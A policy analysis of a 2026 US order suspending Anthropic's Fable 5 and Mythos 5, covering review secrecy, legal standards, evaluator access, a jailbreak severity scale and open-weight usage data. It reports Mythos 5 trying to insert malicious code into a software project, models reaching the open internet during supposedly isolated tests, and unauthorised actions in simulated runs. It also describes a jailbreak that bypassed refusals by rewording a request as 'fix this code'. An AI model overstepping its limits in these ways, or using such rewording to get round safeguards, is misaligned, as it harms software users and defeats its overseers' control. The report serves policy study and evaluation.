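The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

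Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had seen the framework were large, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small company might therefore have to guess at a standard that OpenAI had read. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the government to publish the framework.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". By early November the White House's cyber office had declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing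 Framework*.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a detailed list of attacks that worry the NSA could help an attacker, and developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. These reasons do not justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can object, since none of that would help an attacker.

### How much the government should have to prove

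The main argument for letting the government act quickly is that it can stop access first and judge the technical evidence later, as the export lawyer Loveless explains in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. A public rule would take months, and a court hearing might require the government to describe the weakness while people could still exploit it.

Critics objected more to the absence of any standard than to the speed of the decision. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, called the decision "entirely arbitrary". It was not based on a formal test or an agreed threshold, and the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether officials feared Fable 5 or wanted to punish Anthropic.

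*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests the government might have used. It could judge a model by its marginal risk, as NTIA had done with open weights, or ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Fable 5 might have passed the first test if, as Anthropic maintained, other public models could find the same flaws. It would have failed the second, as would almost any frontier model. The first test requires officials to know what every other model can do, so Hoefer expects agencies to gradually adopt the second because it is easier to apply. He thinks the Commerce Department's testers could supply the evidence, but says nobody has published a rule connecting their findings to a restriction.

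In the essay he published before the June order, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model after an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He limited these risks to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

By October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would have made blocking a model much harder. The government would have had to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because model evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden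 some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The evidence the government is known to have had on 12 June, a report of minor flaws and an unconfirmed suspicion about Chinese access, could hardly have met that test. If Anthropic was right about Fable 5, a judge would have correctly refused the order. But the test would also stop the government from acting when it has good reason to suspect a serious danger and needs a few days to investigate.

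The test suits open-weight models particularly poorly. Before a developer publishes the weights, officials may know that a model can help with an attack but not who will use it or when, so it is hard to call the risk imminent. Once somebody is about to use a downloaded copy, the evidence may be strong enough for a judge, but an order to the developer can no longer retrieve that copy.

A better rule for hosted models would let the government act quickly but make its orders expire. If Commerce's order had needed a judge's approval to last more than ten days, the department could still have stopped access on 12 June, but would have had to justify a longer shutdown by 22 June. The judge could have examined classified evidence in private. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar temporary power, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule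 the president. Such a rule would not have prevented the shutdown of Fable 5, but it might have shortened it.

### What review before release can and cannot do

Reviewing a model before release avoids the worst practical problems of withdrawing it. Nobody depends on the model yet, and the developer still controls the weights, even if it plans to publish them. Because the government knows who has access, it can also ask for changes without a nationality check. If officials find a serious weakness, the developer can fix it while the public keeps using the previous model.

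But reviewers can only find what they think to look for. Thousands of hours of testing before Fable 5 came out did not reveal the bypass that Amazon's researchers found within three days. Another 30 days of testing may or may not have revealed it. Once a model is public, far more people try things on it than any agency can employ, so a government that reviews models in advance will still sometimes want to withdraw one.

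A delay before release is also harder for outsiders to challenge than a withdrawal. Legion could describe what it lost when it lost access to Fable 5. A company that might have used GPT-5.6 two weeks earlier has no contract to cite, and may not know that the government asked for a delay. The developer knows, but may be reluctant to object because it will need the same officials' cooperation for its next model.

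The trusted partners get new models before others do. This is sensible if they are hospitals and power companies repairing their software before attackers get the same tools. But the executive order does not define "trusted partner", and the Center for American Progress warns that a president could in theory give the Republican Party a new model before an election and keep it from the Democrats. Just Security expects the large AI companies to benefit too, since they help write the rules for everyone.

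Advance review also depends on developers submitting their models. A Chinese company that publishes weights has no reason to wait for the NSA. The American framework did not initially cover open-weight models, although these are the models a government most needs to examine before release.

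## Effects on safety evaluation and research

Governments depend on people outside the AI companies to find out what a model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. The June order shut out most of those people, along with some of the Anthropic staff who would have to fix any faults the outsiders found.

### Who lost access

For 14 days, until 26 June, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to work with Mythos 5. For Fable 5, the requirement lasted 18 days, until 30 June. The letter of 26 June, which Reddie quotes, lifted it only for Mythos 5. For the next four days, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

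Anthropic has not published how many of its employees are foreign nationals. Figures from 30 to 70 per cent circulated online, but they were guesses and did not separate out permanent residents, whom the ordinary deemed export rule exempts.

Outside researchers, including Americans, lost access to Fable 5. Some had helped Anthropic look for jailbreaks before the release, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), and after it anyone with an account could look for more. From the night of 12 June until 1 July, only government testers and Anthropic's own staff could do so. They were therefore the only people who could find out whether somebody might develop Amazon's technique into something worse, which was the government's best argument for the shutdown.

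Security teams lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws since April, but they used Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover, so the figure does not measure the order's effect. Teams that still had Mythos Preview lost only the additional capabilities of Mythos 5. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the halt would cut short a period of early experiments while defenders had only a limited head start on attackers.

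Some foreign organisations waited much longer for Mythos 5 than the American ones on the government's list. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the model only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The controls had ended more than two months earlier, so they explain only part of the delay.

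The order also covered the British staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), who had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. It is unclear how long they went without Mythos 5, but they were testing it in July (AISI, 2026).

### Delayed repairs and interrupted tests

In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Some of them were presumably foreign. A team that loses an engineer can lose more than that engineer's own work. If the person who designed a classifier has to leave the team because she is on a visa, her American colleagues may spend days working out the reasons for design choices she could have explained in an hour.

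The order named two models but not the classifiers, which are separate systems, so foreign staff could probably keep improving them. But they could not lawfully run one with Fable 5 to see whether it blocked Amazon's technique. Anthropic still finished the repair in about two weeks, though nobody outside the company knows how much sooner a full team would have done it.

An interruption can also make a test misleading. In April the UK AISI gave Mythos Preview a simulated attack on a computer network that took 32 steps, and the model completed it in three of ten attempts. Testers repeat an exercise like this because a model does not behave the same way every time. Suppose they had lost access after five attempts. If the three successes could have come at any point in the ten, the chance that all of them came in the second half is

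(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) = 60 ÷ 720 = 1/12,

or about 8 per cent. In that case the testers would have seen five failures and no successes, and might have reported that the model could not complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so.

Testers can resume an interrupted evaluation when the model returns, as long as the model and its safeguards are unchanged. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with the same weights but a new classifier for refusing requests. A researcher who had measured in June how often it refused harmless requests could therefore not repeat the measurement in July. Researchers also face this problem without a government order, because developers often update safeguards.

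### Codex and results nobody can repeat

The best-known withdrawal to undermine published research was a company's own decision. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a model that wrote computer code from English instructions. Codex had been free during a trial period, and academics had used it heavily. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out that about a hundred papers relied on it.

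Suppose a paper reported that Codex solved 40 of 100 programming problems. Another researcher needs access to Codex to check this result. If she tries a newer model and it solves 55, she cannot tell whether the paper was wrong or the new model is better. She also cannot test whether a flaw in the original experiment, such as a badly worded prompt, affected the result.

After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex. This allowed some of the work to continue, but the company decided which applications to approve, including those from people who might want to criticise it.

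In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. This protects against permanent loss, and storage is cheap because the file for a very large model fits on a few disks. However, Anthropic did not promise that outsiders could use the stored models. The promise also covers only weights, while a study of Fable 5's safeguards depends just as much on the classifiers. Under a government order, a company may also need a licence to let a researcher use a withdrawn model.

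### The security researchers' open letter

On Sunday 14 June a group of security professionals asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the effort. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had reviewed Amazon's report for Anthropic, was among the first to sign. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures by that evening, and the total reached about 100 the next day. The signatories worked at companies including Adobe, Google, Nvidia and Zoom, but signed as individuals.

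Stamos and colleagues (2026) argued in their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* that the order had taken the best tools from people who repair software while doing little to hinder attackers. They agreed that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but thought that other models could do much the same and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

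Not all the signatories opposed regulation. They asked officials to make any rules through a democratic process and to base them on scientific evaluations developed with industry and academia. They also wanted enforcement to be transparent, to give companies time to fix problems, and to impose restrictions no broader than safety requires. The June order clearly failed to meet their requests for a democratic process and time to fix problems. Whether it was broader than necessary depends on what officials actually feared.

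Most of the signatories had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris had, and she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had. The letter is therefore good evidence of how defenders use these models but weak evidence of what Amazon found.

Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw, but that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn one into a fully automatic attack. He may have been comparing them only with Fable 5. If he meant that no other available model could do this, the Mythos versions did have an unusual ability, and officials had more reason to worry about who was using them than the letter implied.

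According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but produced repairs when they wrote "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested those repairs.

She argued that no one could block the technique without making the model worse at defence. She was partly right, since Anthropic's new classifier blocked it but also stopped harmless requests from programmers more often.

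### What government testers gained

The dispute led Anthropic to promise government testers early access to its safeguards as well as its models. Testers may therefore be able to measure everything a model can do and then see how much of that gets past its filters. Anthropic also promised to send the government its reports on misuse before publishing them, and to provide computing power that it called "significant" without giving a figure.

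The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report that the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would help set and monitor the standards for new models.

The public may not see much of what these testers find. In early June, days after the president's executive order on AI, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that CAISI would probably keep testing models and working with other agencies. The instruction came before the order against Anthropic, so that order did not cause it. But the instruction makes the later gains less valuable to anyone outside government, because independent researchers cannot check tests that CAISI does not publish.

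Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports of security flaws, for outside researchers who find ways round Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It said it was setting up a team to watch the main channels for such reports day and night.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

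A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a level. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

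Amazon has not released its report, but the published facts are enough for a rough score.

| Criterion | What is known | Rough score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the one exploit demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | Worked on several flaws, but mainly for finding and repairing them | Low to middling |
| Ease of weaponisation | A three-word request, then several steps by hand, with test scripts as the main product | Low to middling |
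| Discoverability | Any programmer might type "fix this code", and Moussouris published the phrase on 15 June | High |

Under the draft, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0. On these facts, Amazon's discovery would not have justified urgent action by Anthropic, let alone by the government.

That result depends entirely on the score in the first row, and the evidence for that score comes from Anthropic's own tests, published on 30 June. On 12 June officials had only the company's claim that other models could do the same. A cautious official might have given the jailbreak one point out of four for capability gain until somebody checked. The scoring would then have continued, and the high score for discoverability would have raised the total. The scale would have been most useful that day if it had led both sides to run the comparison with GPT-5.5 first,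 which might have taken an afternoon.

The first criterion also rates a jailbreak relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. Today the same answer scores zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible, but a jailbreak's rating therefore also falls whenever a rival releases a model with the same ability. If every developer's safeguards get a little weaker each year, no single jailbreak may ever score highly. The marginal risk test for open weights had the same weakness in 2024.

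Reviewers may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. One permitted reason for raising it is that nobody can fix the problem soon. Moussouris had argued that nobody could fix this problem at all, so an official could have cited her defence of Fable 5 to justify a higher level. It is unclear whether the draft allows reviewers to raise the level once a zero has ended the scoring.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently it responds to a jailbreak. The draft sets no level at which a government should withdraw a model, so officials would still have to decide that themselves.

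### Whether withdrawals discourage reporting

Amazon's researchers found a weakness, and within days the government had forced a widely used product offline. This might discourage other researchers from reporting weaknesses and developers from looking for them.

There is some support for this worry. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government thought the order would put off AI developers more than their customers. The lawyer asked why a developer would volunteer for government tests if it believed they were inaccurate and could still lead to drastic action. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) relays an unnamed source's claim that Anthropic may have made matters worse by asking Moussouris to review Amazon's report, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". If that is true, developers have a reason to avoid second opinions or to choose reviewers for their politics.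 But the lawyer's view is a prediction, and the claim about Moussouris is gossip, though from someone said to know the administration's thinking.

People have continued to report flaws since June, including much more alarming ones. The UK AISI disclosed that Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real software project during a test. In September, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during tests that should have been isolated from it. Commerce did not order the models withdrawn over any of these disclosures, which may have reassured developers that admitting a problem does not always lead to an order.

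These disclosures do not rule out deterrence, because there is no record of the reports people decided not to make. A better test would compare the number of jailbreak reports before and after 12 June. Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 cannot provide the earlier figures because it opened only after the order.

There is no good evidence that reporting has fallen. The order is more likely to affect whom people tell than whether they report. Amazon told both Anthropic and the government. A researcher who wants a flaw fixed but fears a shutdown can tell only the developer, while a rival company now has a reason to tell the government first.

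### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AISI. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received the model and that no developer had withheld a major model from the institute in this way before. Anthropic has not explained its decision. A British government spokesperson told ITPro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*) that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier, so it had not lost access to all American models.

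Commerce had lifted the June order two months earlier, and the institute had used Mythos 5 since then. The order was therefore not a legal obstacle, and there is no evidence that it influenced Anthropic's choice.

Anthropic may also have withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers because of the institute's July test, in which the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations, but a general pause would not explain why American testers received Mythos 5.1 and British testers did not.

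Pressure from Washington would explain that difference. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their latest models from the UK AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy may have applied to Mythos 5.1. It is harder to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had already finished testing that model.

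The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). In July, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) had already described the administration's approach to these models as volatile.

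Early access matters because a developer can still change the model. In 2025 Anthropic said it had given government testers several versions of a system during its development, along with data about its classifiers, and had changed its defences because of what they found. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The UK AISI was well placed to test the reported improvement because it had found misbehaviour in Mythos 5, but it did not have the new model before the release.

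Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and thought the British institute had more capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make testing compulsory because an institute that tests only what companies choose to give it "has no teeth". A British law could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but it would be less effective for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to selected American organisations.

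### How an order could exempt evaluators

Lutnick's second letter made all its exemptions in a single sentence, so exempting Anthropic's staff in the first letter would have taken very little drafting. The company could then have put its whole team on the repair that night. These employees had been working on the models until that afternoon, so cutting off their access for two weeks did very little to keep any of them from passing secrets to another government. Even with an exemption, the government could still have excluded any individual it had reason to suspect.

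Outside evaluators are harder to exempt because someone has to decide who qualifies. The government could draw up a list quickly, but officials could leave out their critics. Officials may already influence who gets access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that developers now need government approval for the partners who receive restricted models, although a White House official said companies' participation was voluntary.

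A fairer rule would exempt any evaluator who already had a testing agreement with the developer the day before the order. Neither side could then pick testers to suit its case. In June this would probably have covered the UK AISI. Security teams that use a model to repair their own software would need a separate exemption, like those the Wassenaar countries eventually adopted for reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

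The exempted evaluators would use the model on the developer's servers, through named individual accounts, and would never receive the weights. Anthropic could have managed this, because it would have had to check only a few hundred names instead of every customer's nationality. After what happened in July, the evaluators should also have to keep their most dangerous tests off the open internet.

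The developer should keep the model running for researchers exactly as it was on the day of the order, including its old classifiers. Researchers could then repeat the test that caused the alarm, try it on other companies' models, and compare the results after the repair. They should be free to publish their findings once the developer has fixed the flaw. In June, almost everyone who argued about Amazon's report, including most of the open letter's signers, had to do so without having read it.

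## Effects on the use of open-weight models

On Monday 15 June, three days after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, shares in the Chinese developer Z.AI rose by more than 30 per cent in Hong Kong. The company had just announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model for programming. It wrote on social media that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) took this as a clear reference to the American order.

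Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint told Gordon that the order would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". Customers who feared another shutdown would prefer a model they could download and keep. In the 1990s, American export rules similarly helped a German encryption supplier win European banks as customers.

People used Chinese open-weight models far more in 2026 than in 2025. The order may not have contributed much to this growth, which began months before it, and the Chinese models were also very cheap.

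### Whom the figures cover

Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many models. Open-weight models processed 11 per cent of the gateway's tokens in April and 29 per cent in June, while accounting for just under 4 per cent of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

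For those shares, Vercel counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI, and only when they serve their own models. It leaves out open-weight models from other developers, such as Google's Gemma, so the true share of open-weight models was higher. The customers counted were sending requests to the Chinese developers' own services, which those developers could cut off. A firm that wanted protection from a shutdown would have downloaded the weights, or at least chosen a host it trusted.

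OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. American companies on it sent more than 30 per cent of their tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February, with a peak of 46 per cent, according to CNBC figures that Quartz (2026) reported in July. The share was 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports a later Bloomberg figure of roughly 60 per cent, so CNBC and Bloomberg must have counted differently.

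Journalists often quote OpenRouter's data because it is public, but *Chinese open source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (TBPN Digest, 2026) estimates that OpenRouter carries only 1 to 2 per cent of the world's tokens. The investor Tunguz (2026) points out that its rankings exclude requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A developer who uses only Claude, for example, has little reason to go through a marketplace such as OpenRouter. Its data is therefore a better guide to changes over time than to shares of the whole market.

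In *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, tracks American businesses' payments to model-serving platforms. These platforms offer many models, including Chinese and open-weight ones. Among businesses that spent money on AI, the share paying for such a platform rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 5.8 per cent in June. Some of these businesses may have used the platforms only for closed models. Ramp's customers also probably adopt AI sooner than other firms, a criticism that Ramp's economist, Kharazian, accepts as fair in *How we built The Ramp AI Index*.

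None of these sources includes models that companies run on their own machines. A withdrawal order should encourage this kind of use most, so the figures could miss part of the order's effect.

### Growth before 12 June

DeepSeek released its V4 models in May. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from under 1 per cent in April to 17 per cent in May and 22.6 per cent in June. The combined share of the other three open-weight developers fell from about 10 per cent in April to 6.4 per cent in June. DeepSeek therefore accounts for all of the rise in the open-weight share from 11 to 29 per cent, and about three-quarters of its gain came in May, before Fable 5 was released.

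The OpenRouter figures have a similar history. 华尔街见闻's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from a Chinese financial news service, shows that American companies' use of Chinese models first passed their use of American ones in March. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models ranked first among all users for thirty weeks in a row, up to the week that ended on 22 November. The first of those weeks therefore ended on 3 May, nearly six weeks before the order.

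Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), a daily tracker of the ten largest developers on OpenRouter, shows closed models leading open ones 60 to 40 in market share in March, and open models leading by the same margin in mid-June. The order had been in force for only a few days by then, so it explains little of the change.

By that spring, several American AI companies had moved customers from flat-rate subscriptions to per-token pricing, which made the cost of each task much more visible and gave companies a reason to look for cheaper models. Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta began to cap their AI use, according to Digital Today. A week before the order, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Is Too Expensive, Microsoft's AI Chief Warns* relayed reports that American firms were turning to DeepSeek to save money.

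### What a token cost

Vercel's June figures give a rough price comparison. Suppose the gateway handled 100 million tokens for $100. Open-weight models would have handled 29 million of them for less than $4, and all other models 71 million for more than $96:

open-weight: $4 ÷ 29 = $0.14 per million tokens, at most

other models: $96 ÷ 71 = $1.35 per million tokens, at least

0.14 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.10

A token from an open-weight model therefore cost at most about a tenth as much as the average token from other models. Vercel calculates spending from published list prices, so customers with discounts may have paid less. Customers also used the two groups of models for different work. They sent DeepSeek a lot of routine work and kept Anthropic's models for tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences.

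Prices for particular models were further apart. Gordon compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at $3.48 per million output tokens, with Fable 5, at $50. Few customers would have been choosing between the two, since V4 Pro was only roughly as good as the models Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February and March. But Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that most corporate work does not need the smartest model available.

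A low price per token can mislead when a model uses more tokens to do the same job. In one comparison, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 needed 16,000. If each GLM-5.2 token cost a sixth as much, the task would cost

(42,000 ÷ 16,000) × 1/6 ≈ 0.44

times as much as with GPT-5.5. That is a saving of a little over half, and much less than the price list suggests.

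Cheap models had been on sale long before DeepSeek V4, so price alone can't explain why use jumped in May. Vercel attributes the jump to V4 being the first model at its price that customers found good enough for finished products. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), an analysis of a year of data up to April, had likewise found that the developers with the lowest prices were gaining ground, rather than those with the best test results.

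### What a causal test would need

Separating the order's effect from these other causes would require daily usage figures for the weeks before 12 June, the 18 days of the suspension, and the weeks after 1 July. If people turned to open-weight models only because they could not use Fable 5, use of those models should have jumped on 13 June and dropped back in July. It should have stayed high after the jump if the order permanently scared customers away from American hosts.

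The researcher would also have to mark everything else that might have moved the figures.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Likely effect on open-weight use |
|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek's V4 models arrive at very low prices | Up |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Down |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | Up |
| 15 to 17 June | Z.AI launches GLM-5.2 | Up |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners | Up |
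| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Down |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Up |
| By mid-August | OpenAI and Anthropic bring out cheaper offers | Down |

The August entry covers OpenAI's 80 per cent price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that series, and Anthropic's launch of Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes both as attempts to keep customers who were leaving for Chinese models.

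GLM-5.2 complicates estimates of the order's effect the most, because it was released while Fable 5 was unavailable. According to Gordon's article, it was out by 15 June, and Vercel dates its availability to developers from 16 June. A large model takes longer than four days to train, so Z.AI must have been planning the launch before the order, though it may have chosen the date to take advantage of the order.

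Even with good daily data, researchers would lack a comparison group, because Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone. When Italy suspended ChatGPT, by contrast, economists could compare Italian programmers with French ones. Researchers could instead compare customers who had used Fable 5 with Anthropic customers who had not, or foreign companies with American ones, since foreign companies had more reason to fear a second order. Vercel has records of which teams used which models, so it could probably make the first comparison itself.

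### Four weeks on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, comes closest to such a test. It used OpenRouter's daily data on 446 models to total each developer's prompt tokens (the text users send) for each week of June. It concluded that Anthropic had lost 3.1 percentage points of the market in two weeks and that Z.AI had gained most of that share.

| Share of prompt tokens (%) | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
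|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| Google | 10.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Z.AI | 0 | 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8 | 67.6 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| The five Chinese developers together | 66.8 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 65.8 |

The last two rows, which add up the post's figures for the separate companies, suggest instead that most of Z.AI's new traffic could have come from other Chinese models. Z.AI gained 6.7 points, but the other four Chinese developers lost 7.7 points over the same four weeks, so the Chinese total fell by only about one point.

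The table leaves out some developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba. The companies in it account for nearly all the traffic in the first week and about 95 per cent in the last. Even if every missing token in the last week had gone to a Chinese model, the Chinese share would have risen by less than four points.

The loss of 3.1 points also depends on starting from the week in which Anthropic released Fable 5. Measured from the week before, Anthropic lost 1.5 points, while Google, whose models the order did not cover, lost 3.2. Because OpenRouter's total traffic was growing, Anthropic's volume still rose by more than a fifth, from about 4.6 trillion prompt tokens in the first week of June to about 5.6 trillion in the last, even with its best model switched off.

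Z.AI's daily traffic rose when GLM-5.2 became available, not when Fable 5 was withdrawn on the night of 12 June. Until the new model arrived, Z.AI had only the older GLM-5.1 to offer, which had averaged about 63 billion tokens a day earlier in June. GLM-5.1 handled 42 billion tokens on Saturday 13 June, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. As GLM-5.2 became available, Z.AI's traffic reached 262 billion on Tuesday and 600 billion on Wednesday. This is limited evidence, because it covers one developer and only three days between the two events, including a weekend.

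Much of the traffic in those first days went to the older model, GLM-5.1. The blog post suggests that software may have sent requests to it automatically when GLM-5.2 could not take them, or that developers may have been trying both, but says it is unclear which. The post also contains errors. It dates GLM-5.2 to one day after the ban instead of four, and the return of Fable 5 to 3 July instead of 1 July. The zeros for Z.AI in its weekly table cannot be right either, since 63 billion tokens a day is nearly 2 per cent of that week's traffic.

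### How much the order could explain

The demand that the suspension displaced was fairly small. Anthropic handled 32 per cent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in June. In the month after Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The suspension covered 18 of June's 30 days. If the same proportion held on Vercel, and every single Fable 5 user had switched to an open-weight model, the open-weight share for June would have risen by

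0.32 × 0.06 × 18/30 ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points.

Vercel's early figures allow for a larger effect. In its first four days, Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic had offered no other models, Fable 5 would have accounted for only about 18 per cent of Anthropic's requests. The same calculation then gives 3.5 points, compared with the 18-point rise in the open-weight share between April and June. In reality, many of these users probably went back to Opus 4.8, which they could do without changing supplier.

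This limit applies only to people who had been using Fable 5. The order could also have worried companies that had never tried it. If so, Ramp's figures should show more businesses signing up for model-serving platforms afterwards. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the share of businesses paying for one grew at almost the same pace from January to June (about 0.26 percentage points a month) as from June to August (0.3 points a month), and reached 6.4 per cent in August.

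These businesses did not leave Anthropic either. In June, 93.2 per cent of those paying for a model-serving platform also paid Anthropic, and the share of all businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points, to 42.4 per cent. The firms on these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, 23 times as much as the typical business that buys AI. They appear to be heavy AI users that added cheap models to the ones they already used.

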